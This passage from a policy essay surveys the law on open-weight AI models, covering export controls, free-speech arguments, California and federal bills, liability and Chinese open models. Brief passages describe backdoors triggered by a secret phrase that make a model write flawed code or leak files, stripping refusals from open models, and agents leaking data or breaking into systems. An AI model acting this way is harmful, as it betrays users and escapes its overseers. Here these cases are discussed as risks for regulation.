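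Such a letter could do little about weights already on the internet. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only at the right chokepoints. The effect of a letter from Commerce to a company that was about to publish is less clear. The wording of the exemption suggests that the company could respond by posting the weights, which would take them outside the regulations. No court appears to have ruled on this, and few companies would want to be the first to test it.

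Commerce could also narrow the exemption, as it did in 2020 for files that let a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine make the main parts of a gun. Those files remain under export control even when posted online. A similar exception for dangerous models would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment.

### Are weights protected speech?

The challengers would rely on *Bernstein v. United States*. In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program. At the time, the government classed strong encryption as a munition and required him to get a licence before posting his source code. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him, two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers express scientific ideas in source code, much as mathematicians do in equations.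 It held that the licensing rules were a prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before speaking) and lacked necessary protections such as firm time limits and court review.

*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The panel stressed that it was not calling all software expressive. The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court agreed in 2000 that source code is protected speech. But in 2001 a third upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the government may regulate what code does even though code is also speech.

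Model weights are harder to defend as protected speech than source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights function mainly as instructions for machines. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, likewise conclude that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. They still classify a government restriction on open release as a prior restraint, so they do not think the government has unlimited power to impose one.

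The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued to the government that the First Amendment limits its power to restrict the publication of open models. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, goes further and describes language models as "pure speech" because they are built from human expression and model it. On that view, courts would allow a restriction only if it was narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest.

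Rozenshtein's distinction seems the stronger argument, since nobody can learn an idea by reading a file of weights. But weights still have some protection. The Supreme Court once struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, and a language model is at least as closely connected to speech as ink is. The government would have a better chance of defending a rule about what a model can do, such as help someone make a pathogen, than a rule about the opinions it expresses.

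Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether the First Amendment protects model weights, but still recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. This is sensible advice for Congress, because a quick decision and a right of appeal would add little to the regulator's work, and a court could strike down the whole system without them.

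### The NTIA's advice in 2024

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, what to do about powerful models with widely available weights. In July 2024 the NTIA advised the government to monitor these models but not to restrict them for now.

The NTIA said that open weights let smaller organisations take part in AI research, made the market less dependent on a few large developers, and allowed people to use a model without sharing their data with anyone. It also accepted that people could misuse open models and that nobody could recall them. But it judged open models by their marginal risk, and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

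The NTIA proposed that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and act if necessary. Officials would choose indicators for particular dangers, set thresholds that would signal a possible change of policy, and track how far open models trailed closed ones. The NTIA did not name a level of ability at which developers should keep weights private. The executive order had already listed the main dangers as help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and models that evade human control. If the marginal risks came to outweigh the benefits, the government could restrict access to some weights or choose a milder measure.

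The plan was reasonable, but it depended on someone carrying it out. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and no law requires anyone to set the thresholds. AISI's hacking results for Kimi K3.1 Pro are the sort of evidence that should prompt a review. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, calls the NTIA's report the most thorough policy document on the subject, but criticises it for focusing almost entirely on weights and neglecting data, code and the other parts of an AI system.

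### The fight over SB 1047

While the NTIA was collecting evidence, California's legislature considered a much stricter approach. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to assess the risks, adopt safeguards, hire auditors and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

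Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, observes that safety proposals too often assume that one company develops a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens afterwards. Two clauses of SB 1047 made this assumption. One required developers to be able to shut a model down, and early drafts seemed to include copies on other people's computers. The other made developers responsible for "derivatives", including versions that strangers had fine-tuned. A company could not comply with either clause once it had published the weights.

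Wiener amended both clauses, along with others that worried companies.

| | Earlier drafts | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Could be read to cover every copy | Only copies and derivatives under the developer's control |
| Modified versions | No clear point at which responsibility passed to the modifier | The modifier became responsible after using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million on fine-tuning |
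| Standard of care | "Reasonable assurance" that the model was safe | "Reasonable care" to prevent unreasonable risks |
| Penalties | Possible before any harm | Mostly limited to actual harm or an imminent threat |

The shutdown amendment solved the problem it addressed, but the amendment on modified versions helped open developers less. Removing a model's safeguards costs far less than $10 million, so the original developer would have stayed responsible for the modification that matters most. That is deliberate in one sense, since a developer can foresee that someone will remove them.

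Nobel and colleagues write that open-weight frontier models could not have satisfied the bill. This is probably too strong for the final version, which required reasonable care rather than continuing control. The developer of a fairly harmless model could have met that standard, but if a model could do serious damage once its refusals were removed, its developer would have found it very hard to show that publishing the weights was reasonable.

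Meta opposed the bill, arguing that it would discourage open release. Google and OpenAI, which kept their best models closed, also opposed it, and OpenAI said that regulating frontier models should be left to the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, although his company xAI had published the weights of its Grok model that March. Musk's support and OpenAI's opposition show that a company's release policy did not determine its view of the bill.

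The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024 and Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected mainly that the bill singled out models by size and cost, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) notes in its analysis of the successor bill.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

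That next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Wiener focused it on disclosure. New York's RAISE Act was initially closer to SB 1047, and the version lawmakers passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to SB 53.

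| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Ban on releasing models that are too risky | Yes | No | No |
| Responsibility for other people's modifications | Yes, up to a limit | No | No |
| Published safety policy | Required | Required of large developers | Required of large developers |
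| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours |
| In force | Never | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heavier duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it, so a developer that does this must also publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. Large developers must also protect unreleased weights from theft, a duty that ends when they publish the weights.

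A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own published safety policy. That applies to any conditions the policy sets for open release, but the law doesn't require the policy to set any.

Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53 and that lawmakers traded away provisions on safety and liability. Those concessions removed the main obstacle for open developers. The law's only safeguard against a bad decision to publish is the embarrassment of having to describe the risks first.

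The threshold also limits which models these laws cover. Meta reports that the largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, less than two-fifths of the threshold. Kimi K3 may also fall below the threshold if it uses only a small fraction of its weights for each token. An open model can therefore be exempt even if its hacking ability worries government testers.

SB 53 counts the compute used for both original training and later fine-tuning towards its threshold for frontier models. Someone could read this to mean that a small company that fine-tunes a very large open model becomes a frontier developer itself. Its low revenue would exempt it from the heavier duties, but clearer wording could save it from paying a lawyer to interpret the law.

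Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, the act requires large developers to protect their weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built on transparency, safety policies and incident reports.

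That October survey of enacted laws does not include Massachusetts. Anthropic had supported a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests every six months, and OpenAI endorsed a version without those tests. The difference matters less for open models than for closed ones. If a later test finds a new danger in an open model, the developer cannot fix the copies other people hold, so tests before release would be more useful.

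Slater credits open-source developers with winning changes to other recent California bills without abandoning the bills' safety goals. They did this by explaining to lawmakers where a proposal did not fit how open-source developers work. That takes technical and legal expertise, which large companies can hire much more easily than volunteer projects.

### The AI Action Plan

By the time California passed SB 53, the federal government had come to publicly support open weights. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, said open models help startups, researchers, and organisations that cannot send sensitive data to a closed developer. The administration also hoped American open models would become worldwide standards. The plan left the choice between open and closed release to developers and promised to help researchers get computing power.

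Two weeks later, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said Washington had been debating a ban on open-weight models only a year before, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). He wanted the United States to export them instead. However, the plan created no legal right to publish, and a president could abandon it more easily than Congress could repeal a law.

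In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had questioned Meta about the LLaMA leak in 2023, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a federal testing programme and hand over code, data and weights on request. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill counts open-source release as deployment and prohibits deployment unless the developer complies. The stated purpose of the tests is to give Congress evidence, so a developer that complied could apparently still release a model that did badly on them.

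### The federal proposals of 2026

The export letter to Anthropic, the break-in at Hugging Face and the dispute over Chinese models made federal rules much more likely in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the Great American AI Act, a June draft, resembled the state laws but covered only companies with more than $50 million in revenue. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws, create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

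*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious proposals under consideration in December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table also includes the White House accord, the only one of the four in effect.

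| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who checks the model | What a developer would need before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary agreement, signed in September | Outside auditors hired by the companies | No legal permission |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Bill | Independent verification organisations | No fixed safety standard to meet, but the government could block the release |
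| MONITOR Act | Bill, announced on 3 December | Independent verification organisations | Approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | A model that meets government standards, and no order blocking it |

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. That version is pending in a House committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version. The July text counts the computing used in later substantial modifications towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). It also requires developers to report unauthorised access to weights as a "critical safety incident".

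If someone stole a model's weights the night before their release, the developer would have to tell the government, even though it could publish the same weights the next morning. The reporting rule is still useful, because an early theft shows that the company's security is poor and may expose models it never intends to publish. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* says it is good that three of the four kinds of incident require no actual harm, but notes that the government could still act only on large events.

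Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would affect open developers most directly, because they would need approval before releasing an advanced model. OpenAI had already publicly called for licensing powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The regulator could approve a cautious launch of a closed model and change its decision later, but it would have only one chance to decide on published weights, so it would have good reason to demand stronger evidence or to delay. A licensing system is also the closest modern equivalent to the rules in *Bernstein*, and the first developer refused a license would probably challenge the refusal under the First Amendment.

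Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, and so well before any weights were released to the public. That would especially help with open models, because tests just before release leave little time to prepare defences.

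CAISI, the government's testing body, could also require limits on how fast a developer's models improve. Publishing a model would weaken those limits, because people who downloaded the weights could keep training it themselves. Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. Open models now catch up with closed ones at hacking in about nine months or less, so the first models the law covered would be at least two generations newer than those its drafters had in mind.

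The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt models would apply almost immediately, but it suits closed models much better than open ones. The same is true of a July bill, described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. The government could also ask American hosts to delete published weights, but private copies would keep running, as Wiener had to accept when he amended SB 1047.

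Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges the leaked draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. That fits poorly with the company's public support for letting the government block models that fail safety tests.

Judging by their sponsors' descriptions, none of these bills would exempt a model merely because its weights are public. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* defends that approach. It calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but argues that ordinary use of these models creates foreseeable risks, which developers should have to reduce as they would for closed models. This is the right starting point, though equal duties will be harder for open developers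 to meet because they have fewer safeguards available.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, asks less of developers. Reuters lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The government's task force has given them until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues, and Reuters reports that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January. Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI have all published weights, so the auditors may examine how they decide on releases. Smaller American developers of open models, such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines, are not on the list. An auditor's criticism could embarrass a signatory, but the accord gives nobody the legal power to stop a company from publishing a model.

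Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both houses in the next Congress.

### Liability for modified models

For now, a person harmed by a modified open model must rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law, which varies from state to state. Suppose a criminal modifies a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, then uses it to shut down a hospital. To win a negligence claim against the developer, the hospital would have to show that publishing the weights was unreasonable and helped cause the damage.

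The developer would answer that a stranger altered the model and then committed a crime with it. Courts often find that a criminal's decision breaks the link between a careless act and the harm, but they do so less readily when the crime was easy to foresee. Developers know that people remove a model's refusals, and several test for it. A disclaimer in the model's licence would not settle the matter, because the hospital never agreed to the licence. No American court appears to have decided such a case about published weights.

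The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. This rule clearly fits an accident like the break-in at Hugging Face. It fits the hospital case less well, because the criminal intended the attack. It would be harder to apply to cases in between, such as when a business downloads a model, fine-tunes it for customer service and gives it internet access, and the model then breaks into a supplier's computers. Either the original developer or the business might have caused the fault.

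SB 1047 would have assigned responsibility for a fine-tuned model's behaviour according to how much the business spent on fine-tuning. A better test would be whether the modification caused the behaviour, though proving that could require experts to compare the original and modified models. Open weights would make the comparison possible if the business had kept its copy.

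## Why are Chinese open-weight models a security issue?

Congress can impose duties on Meta or Nvidia, but the strongest open-weight models come from companies in Beijing and Hangzhou. American officials have therefore debated whether to restrict their use in the United States, while Chinese officials have begun to consider restricting the models' export.

### How China came to lead in open models

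*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) begins its account in late 2022, when the US government cut China off from the most powerful AI chips in October and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. Chinese developers had to catch up with less computing power, and few foreign customers knew them. Publishing weights helped with both problems. A foreign company that downloads a model runs it on its own processors, so the developer does not have to supply computing power, and the company can test the model before relying on it. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* also links the Chinese state's support for open weights to the country's shortage of computing power.

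American companies gave Chinese developers an opportunity when Llama 4 disappointed its users in 2025, Meta kept the first Muse Spark closed, and OpenAI published only models weaker than the ones it sold. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, describes how Chinese developers used low prices and free weights to attract users, whose adaptations improved the models and attracted more users. By March 2026 people had built more than 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen.

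Until the summer of 2026, most customers chose these models because they were cheap and good enough. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced on 16 July, was close to the best models of any kind. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day K3 overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular leaderboard for web programming, a first for a Chinese model. *China* (2026), a briefing by the risk consultancy AKE, reports that independent evaluators ranked K3 third among all model families on several composite tests.

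K3 made it harder for American officials to assume that open models were worse than closed ones, and they were soon discussing restrictions. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 added to the pressure for restrictions in August. Government testers judged it the best open-weight model yet at hacking, and Z.ai was already on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply.

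### Four different worries

Critics of Chinese models worry about dependence on a foreign supplier, hidden behaviour in the models, data exposure, and Chinese developers copying American models. People often treat these worries as one, although the first three depend partly on who runs the model. Criminals could also misuse published weights, but that danger is the same whatever the developer's nationality.

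| Worry | The user runs downloaded weights | An American company hosts the model | A Chinese company hosts the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | The copy keeps working, but better versions may not follow | The same, and the user can change hosts | The host can cut off access |
| Hidden behaviour | Possible, but the model stays the same and the user can study it | Possible, and the host can study the model | Possible, and the host can change the model without notice |
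| Data exposure | No outside company receives the data by default | The American host receives the data | The Chinese host receives the data |
| Copying | Took place during training, if at all | The same | The same |

### Dependence on a supplier

American officials usually explain the security worry by comparing AI with telephone equipment. In 2012 a House committee warned that Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks, but small rural carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Other countries might depend on China even more. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quotes an analyst's warning of a "Huawei model on steroids", in which poorer countries rely on Chinese infrastructure that does not work with American systems. Lawfare gives the example of Ethiopia, which needed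 years and a second Chinese supplier to regain a stronger position in its own phone network.

Comparing Chinese AI models to Huawei equipment, as the chairmen of two House committees do in a November report, exaggerates how hard the models are to replace. A carrier that drops Huawei has to replace the equipment on its masts, while a company that drops Qwen has to connect its software to another model and test it again. The chairmen themselves estimate that replacing models built on Chinese ones can take months, whereas removing the telephone equipment took years.

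A Chinese developer can still withhold its next version or tighten the terms. But American suppliers are not obviously safer for foreigners. Shortly after the US government cut foreign customers off from Fable 5, Saif Khan, another analyst quoted by Axios, predicted that much of the world would lean towards Chinese open weights over American frontier models.

### Hidden behaviour and bias

Political bias in Chinese models is well documented. Chinese rules require public AI services to follow the state's political line, and developers train some of these controls into the weights. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* argues that the controls can survive fine-tuning by a foreign company. It cites China Media Project research on companies that deployed a DeepSeek model abroad. Some tried to remove its bias, not always successfully, and others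 did not try.

This kind of bias can affect work unrelated to politics. In November 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws in 19 per cent of ordinary tests. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27 per cent. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to do this, and suggested that it was a side effect of political training. The firm sells security products, but anyone can download R1 and repeat the test.

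A deliberate backdoor would be more serious. A developer could train a model to behave normally until a secret phrase appears in its input, and then to write flawed code or leak files. Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss the backdoor. If the phrase were four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10,000⁴ = 10¹⁶ possible phrases, and a tester checking a million per second would need about 317 years to try them all.

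Nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese developer has planted such a backdoor. Backdoors are hard to rule out, which is a good reason to keep an unfamiliar model away from power grids and military systems, but weak evidence that any particular model has one. They are hard to rule out in American models too, and outsiders can at least examine the internal workings of an open model.

### Data exposure

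People who use DeepSeek's own app or website send their prompts to a Chinese company, which Chinese law can require to help with state intelligence work. In 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had passed users' prompts to another company in China without their consent. DeepSeek said that it had used that company's cloud service to improve security, and that it had stopped the transfers.

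Downloading the weights avoids this problem, because a file of weights cannot send data anywhere by itself. Microsoft and the other companies that signed July's open letter defended open weights partly for this reason. Using an American host is a compromise, since the host sees the data but the Chinese developer does not. Microsoft was reportedly considering hosting DeepSeek's models, according to FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China.

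The remaining danger comes from the software around the model. An AI agent that can access both confidential files and the internet could leak the files, either because of a backdoor or because an attacker tricked it. A company can reduce this risk by limiting which internet addresses the agent can contact, as it should with an agent built on any model.

### The dispute over distillation

OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2026 that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had distilled their models on a large scale. In April the White House made the same accusation in a memorandum. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*, and Moonshot denied copying Fable to make K3.

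The most detailed official accusation came on 8 September, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory whose title accuses Chinese companies of "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns" against American ones. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to MeriTalk, they said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

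The accusation that Chinese companies collected these answers is believable, since American developers can see the requests their models receive and the agencies have their own intelligence. It is harder to establish how much the answers contributed. A small number of good examples late in training can change a model a great deal, so the volume of text is a poor measure of its effect. Ten billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V3, but DeepSeek passed much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models with about 800,000 examples. Moonshot could not, however, have obtained K3's new architecture by questioning Claude. Distillation probably helped Chinese developers substantially, but the public evidence does not show that it was the core of their work.

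American security analysts worry about China's technical gains and military use of AI as well as lost revenue. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in a June report (CNAS, 2026) that each generation of distilled models lets Chinese developers keep what they have gained, just as AI is starting to speed up AI research. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* finds that Chinese institutions use distilled models, or propose to use them, for surveillance and for military and cyber operations. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, was less worried about the long run, arguing that companies relying on distillation may not keep up as American developers learn to block it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

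Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that American companies disagree about how to respond to Chinese distillation. Developers of closed models lose customers to models distilled from theirs, while many other companies use distillation themselves and do not want the government to treat it as theft. A customer who trains a rival model against a developer's terms has broken a contract, and opening accounts under false names may be fraud, but it is unclear whether anyone owns a model's answers.

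Restricting Chinese weights would do little to stop the copying of American models, since it happens before the Chinese models are released. American developers can do more by checking who their customers are and watching for accounts that send huge numbers of similar questions.

### The House committees' report

In April 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China, opened a joint investigation into American companies' growing use of Chinese models. By July they were also asking whether the United States had an adequate strategy for open models of its own, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026).

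They published their report on 20 November with a press release called *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The committees had obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and security executives, and drew on public research and the September advisory. As the House Homeland Security Committee sets them out, the five findings are:

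1. American companies in many industries already use Chinese open-weight models, but much of this use is hard to track.
2. They choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and no American open model competes on both price and performance.
3. Much of China's apparent progress comes from abilities extracted from American models, and American companies are helping to supply training data.
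4. China publishes weights as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, with support from state policy and capital, and has begun to charge for what it gave away.
5. The risks are growing as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss differences in their behaviour and security.

The evidence for the second finding is strong because it matches what customers say and download. The first is also plausible, although evidence from three technology companies cannot show how widely the rest of the economy uses these models.

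The fourth finding combines facts with a guess about motives. China's cabinet, the State Council, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have written about using cheap technology exports to make users dependent on Chinese products. The committees also say that state funds and subsidised computing help developers bear heavy losses. But American AI companies also lose a lot of money, and Meta published Llama partly to make its technology the standard. A company can want market share without acting for its government. Moonshot may have given K3 a stricter licence simply to make money.

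The recommendations fall under five headings:

- Build an American alternative.
- Know which models are running in American systems.
- Share information about threats and strengthen defences.
- Impose costs on illicit extraction from American models.
- Set lasting rules and work with allies.

The chairmen would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Their recommendation to keep track of models would probably do the most good for the least cost. A company that does not know its customer service software runs on a renamed version of Qwen cannot replace the model or test it properly. Such a record would be just as useful if someone found a dangerous flaw in an American open model.

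### What the United States could do

The mildest option is to test Chinese models and publish the results, as CAISI already does. Congress could go further by requiring American cloud companies to offer only models that pass. This would let the government act on what it finds in a particular model, but it would not affect people who run their own copies.

Procurement rules would bind the government and its suppliers. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill from June 2025, would keep federal agencies from using AI made by companies in China and other rival countries, with exceptions for research and testing. Such a rule is fairly easy to enforce, because agencies can write it into contracts. It also targets government systems, where the worries about dependence and hidden behaviour are greatest. Its main weakness is that a contractor may unknowingly use a banned model that has been renamed.

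The administration could also punish the developers by putting them on the Entity List. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) said in July that the administration seemed certain to add more Chinese technology companies. Listing makes it harder for a company to buy American chips and software, but it does not bar Americans from downloading what the company publishes. Z.ai had been on the list since January 2025, and Hugging Face, an American company, still used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in.

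A general ban would go much further. The Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* reported after K3's release that the White House and Congress were considering proposals to ban or severely limit such models, and that most of Silicon Valley objected. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to prohibit the import of Chinese AI technology, worded so broadly that it might make downloading DeepSeek's weights a crime.

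The alternative is to give companies a better American model to choose. The AI Action Plan promised researchers more computing power. The CREATE AI Act, which members of Congress reintroduced in 2025, would give researchers a permanent shared national computing resource. That would help universities train open models, but a programme spread over thousands of projects is unlikely to produce a rival to K3. Government contracts for American open models might do more, because they would give companies such as Reflection AI a steady income.

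### Why critics expect a ban to fail

A ban on downloadable files would be hard to enforce. K3's weights fit on a few ordinary hard drives, and servers in other countries would keep offering them. American officials could order Hugging Face to delete its copies and check each file's digital fingerprint, but fine-tuning the model changes the fingerprint. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, 2026) asks whether anyone could implement such a ban at all. Just Security argues more broadly that American policy has long relied on controlling access to key technologies, and that the assumptions behind this approach may no longer hold.

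The government's 2024 ban on Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, worked because antivirus software is of little use without frequent updates. Once the company could no longer supply updates, customers had to leave. A ban on a model would not have the same effect on people who had already downloaded it, because the model needs no updates to keep working.

Mostly legitimate businesses and researchers would obey a ban. Startups would pay more for closed models, and safety researchers would lose models whose inner workings they can study. Criminals would keep their copies, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei pointed out in July. A ban might also face a First Amendment challenge, and by law the president's emergency powers over trade don't cover "informational materials". Nobody knows whether a court would decide that this term includes model weights.

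These objections are strongest against a ban meant to stop hacking. If the aim is to keep American companies from depending on Chinese models, it matters less that criminals would ignore the law, because most companies would obey it. But procurement rules and limits for critical infrastructure would protect the most sensitive systems while doing much less harm. A general ban would be easier to justify if somebody found a real backdoor in a Chinese model, or once American open models were good enough for companies to switch without much loss.

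### Beijing's support for open release

On 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced K3, President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", as quoted by The Wire China. In the same speech he called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure.

Chinese officials had reason to want both. Open models win users abroad, and China offers them to poorer countries as a public good. But anyone who downloads a Chinese model can also use it to attack Chinese banks and power stations. Nine days before the speech, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, observed in August that people had been predicting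 a crackdown since DeepSeek's R1, but the open releases had continued.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones.

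| Proposed treatment | AI technologies |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | Core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data |
| Prohibited | AI agents for defence, critical infrastructure and core government work |
| Prohibited | AI that generates and mutates malicious code |
| Restricted | Models with at least two trillion parameters, or with certain world-leading abilities |
| Restricted | AI that helps find software vulnerabilities |
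| Restricted | Some designs for AI chips and memory chips |

Chan (2026) notes in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed two trillion parameters, though the ministries named no models. Size is a crude measure, since DeepSeek-V3 alarmed American developers with about a third as many parameters. The clause about abilities could cover smaller models, depending on how officials measure ability.

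According to Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said that whether the controls would apply to a given kind of access depends on whether it moves restricted technology from China to another country.

| How foreigners would get a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
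| A new open-source release | Needs a licence, which the ministry would grant automatically |
| Installation on computers abroad | Needs a licence, automatic in lower-risk cases such as the developer's own foreign cloud |
| A programming interface, website, app or online software service | Outside the controls |
| A light version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |

The draft would therefore cover new weights without stopping most developers from publishing them. The ministry says an automatic licence would let a company export almost as soon as it files. But the company would still have to file, which would give officials advance notice of a release and a procedure they could later tighten. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the proposal as a sign that Beijing can cut off the supply, though it is not doing so now.

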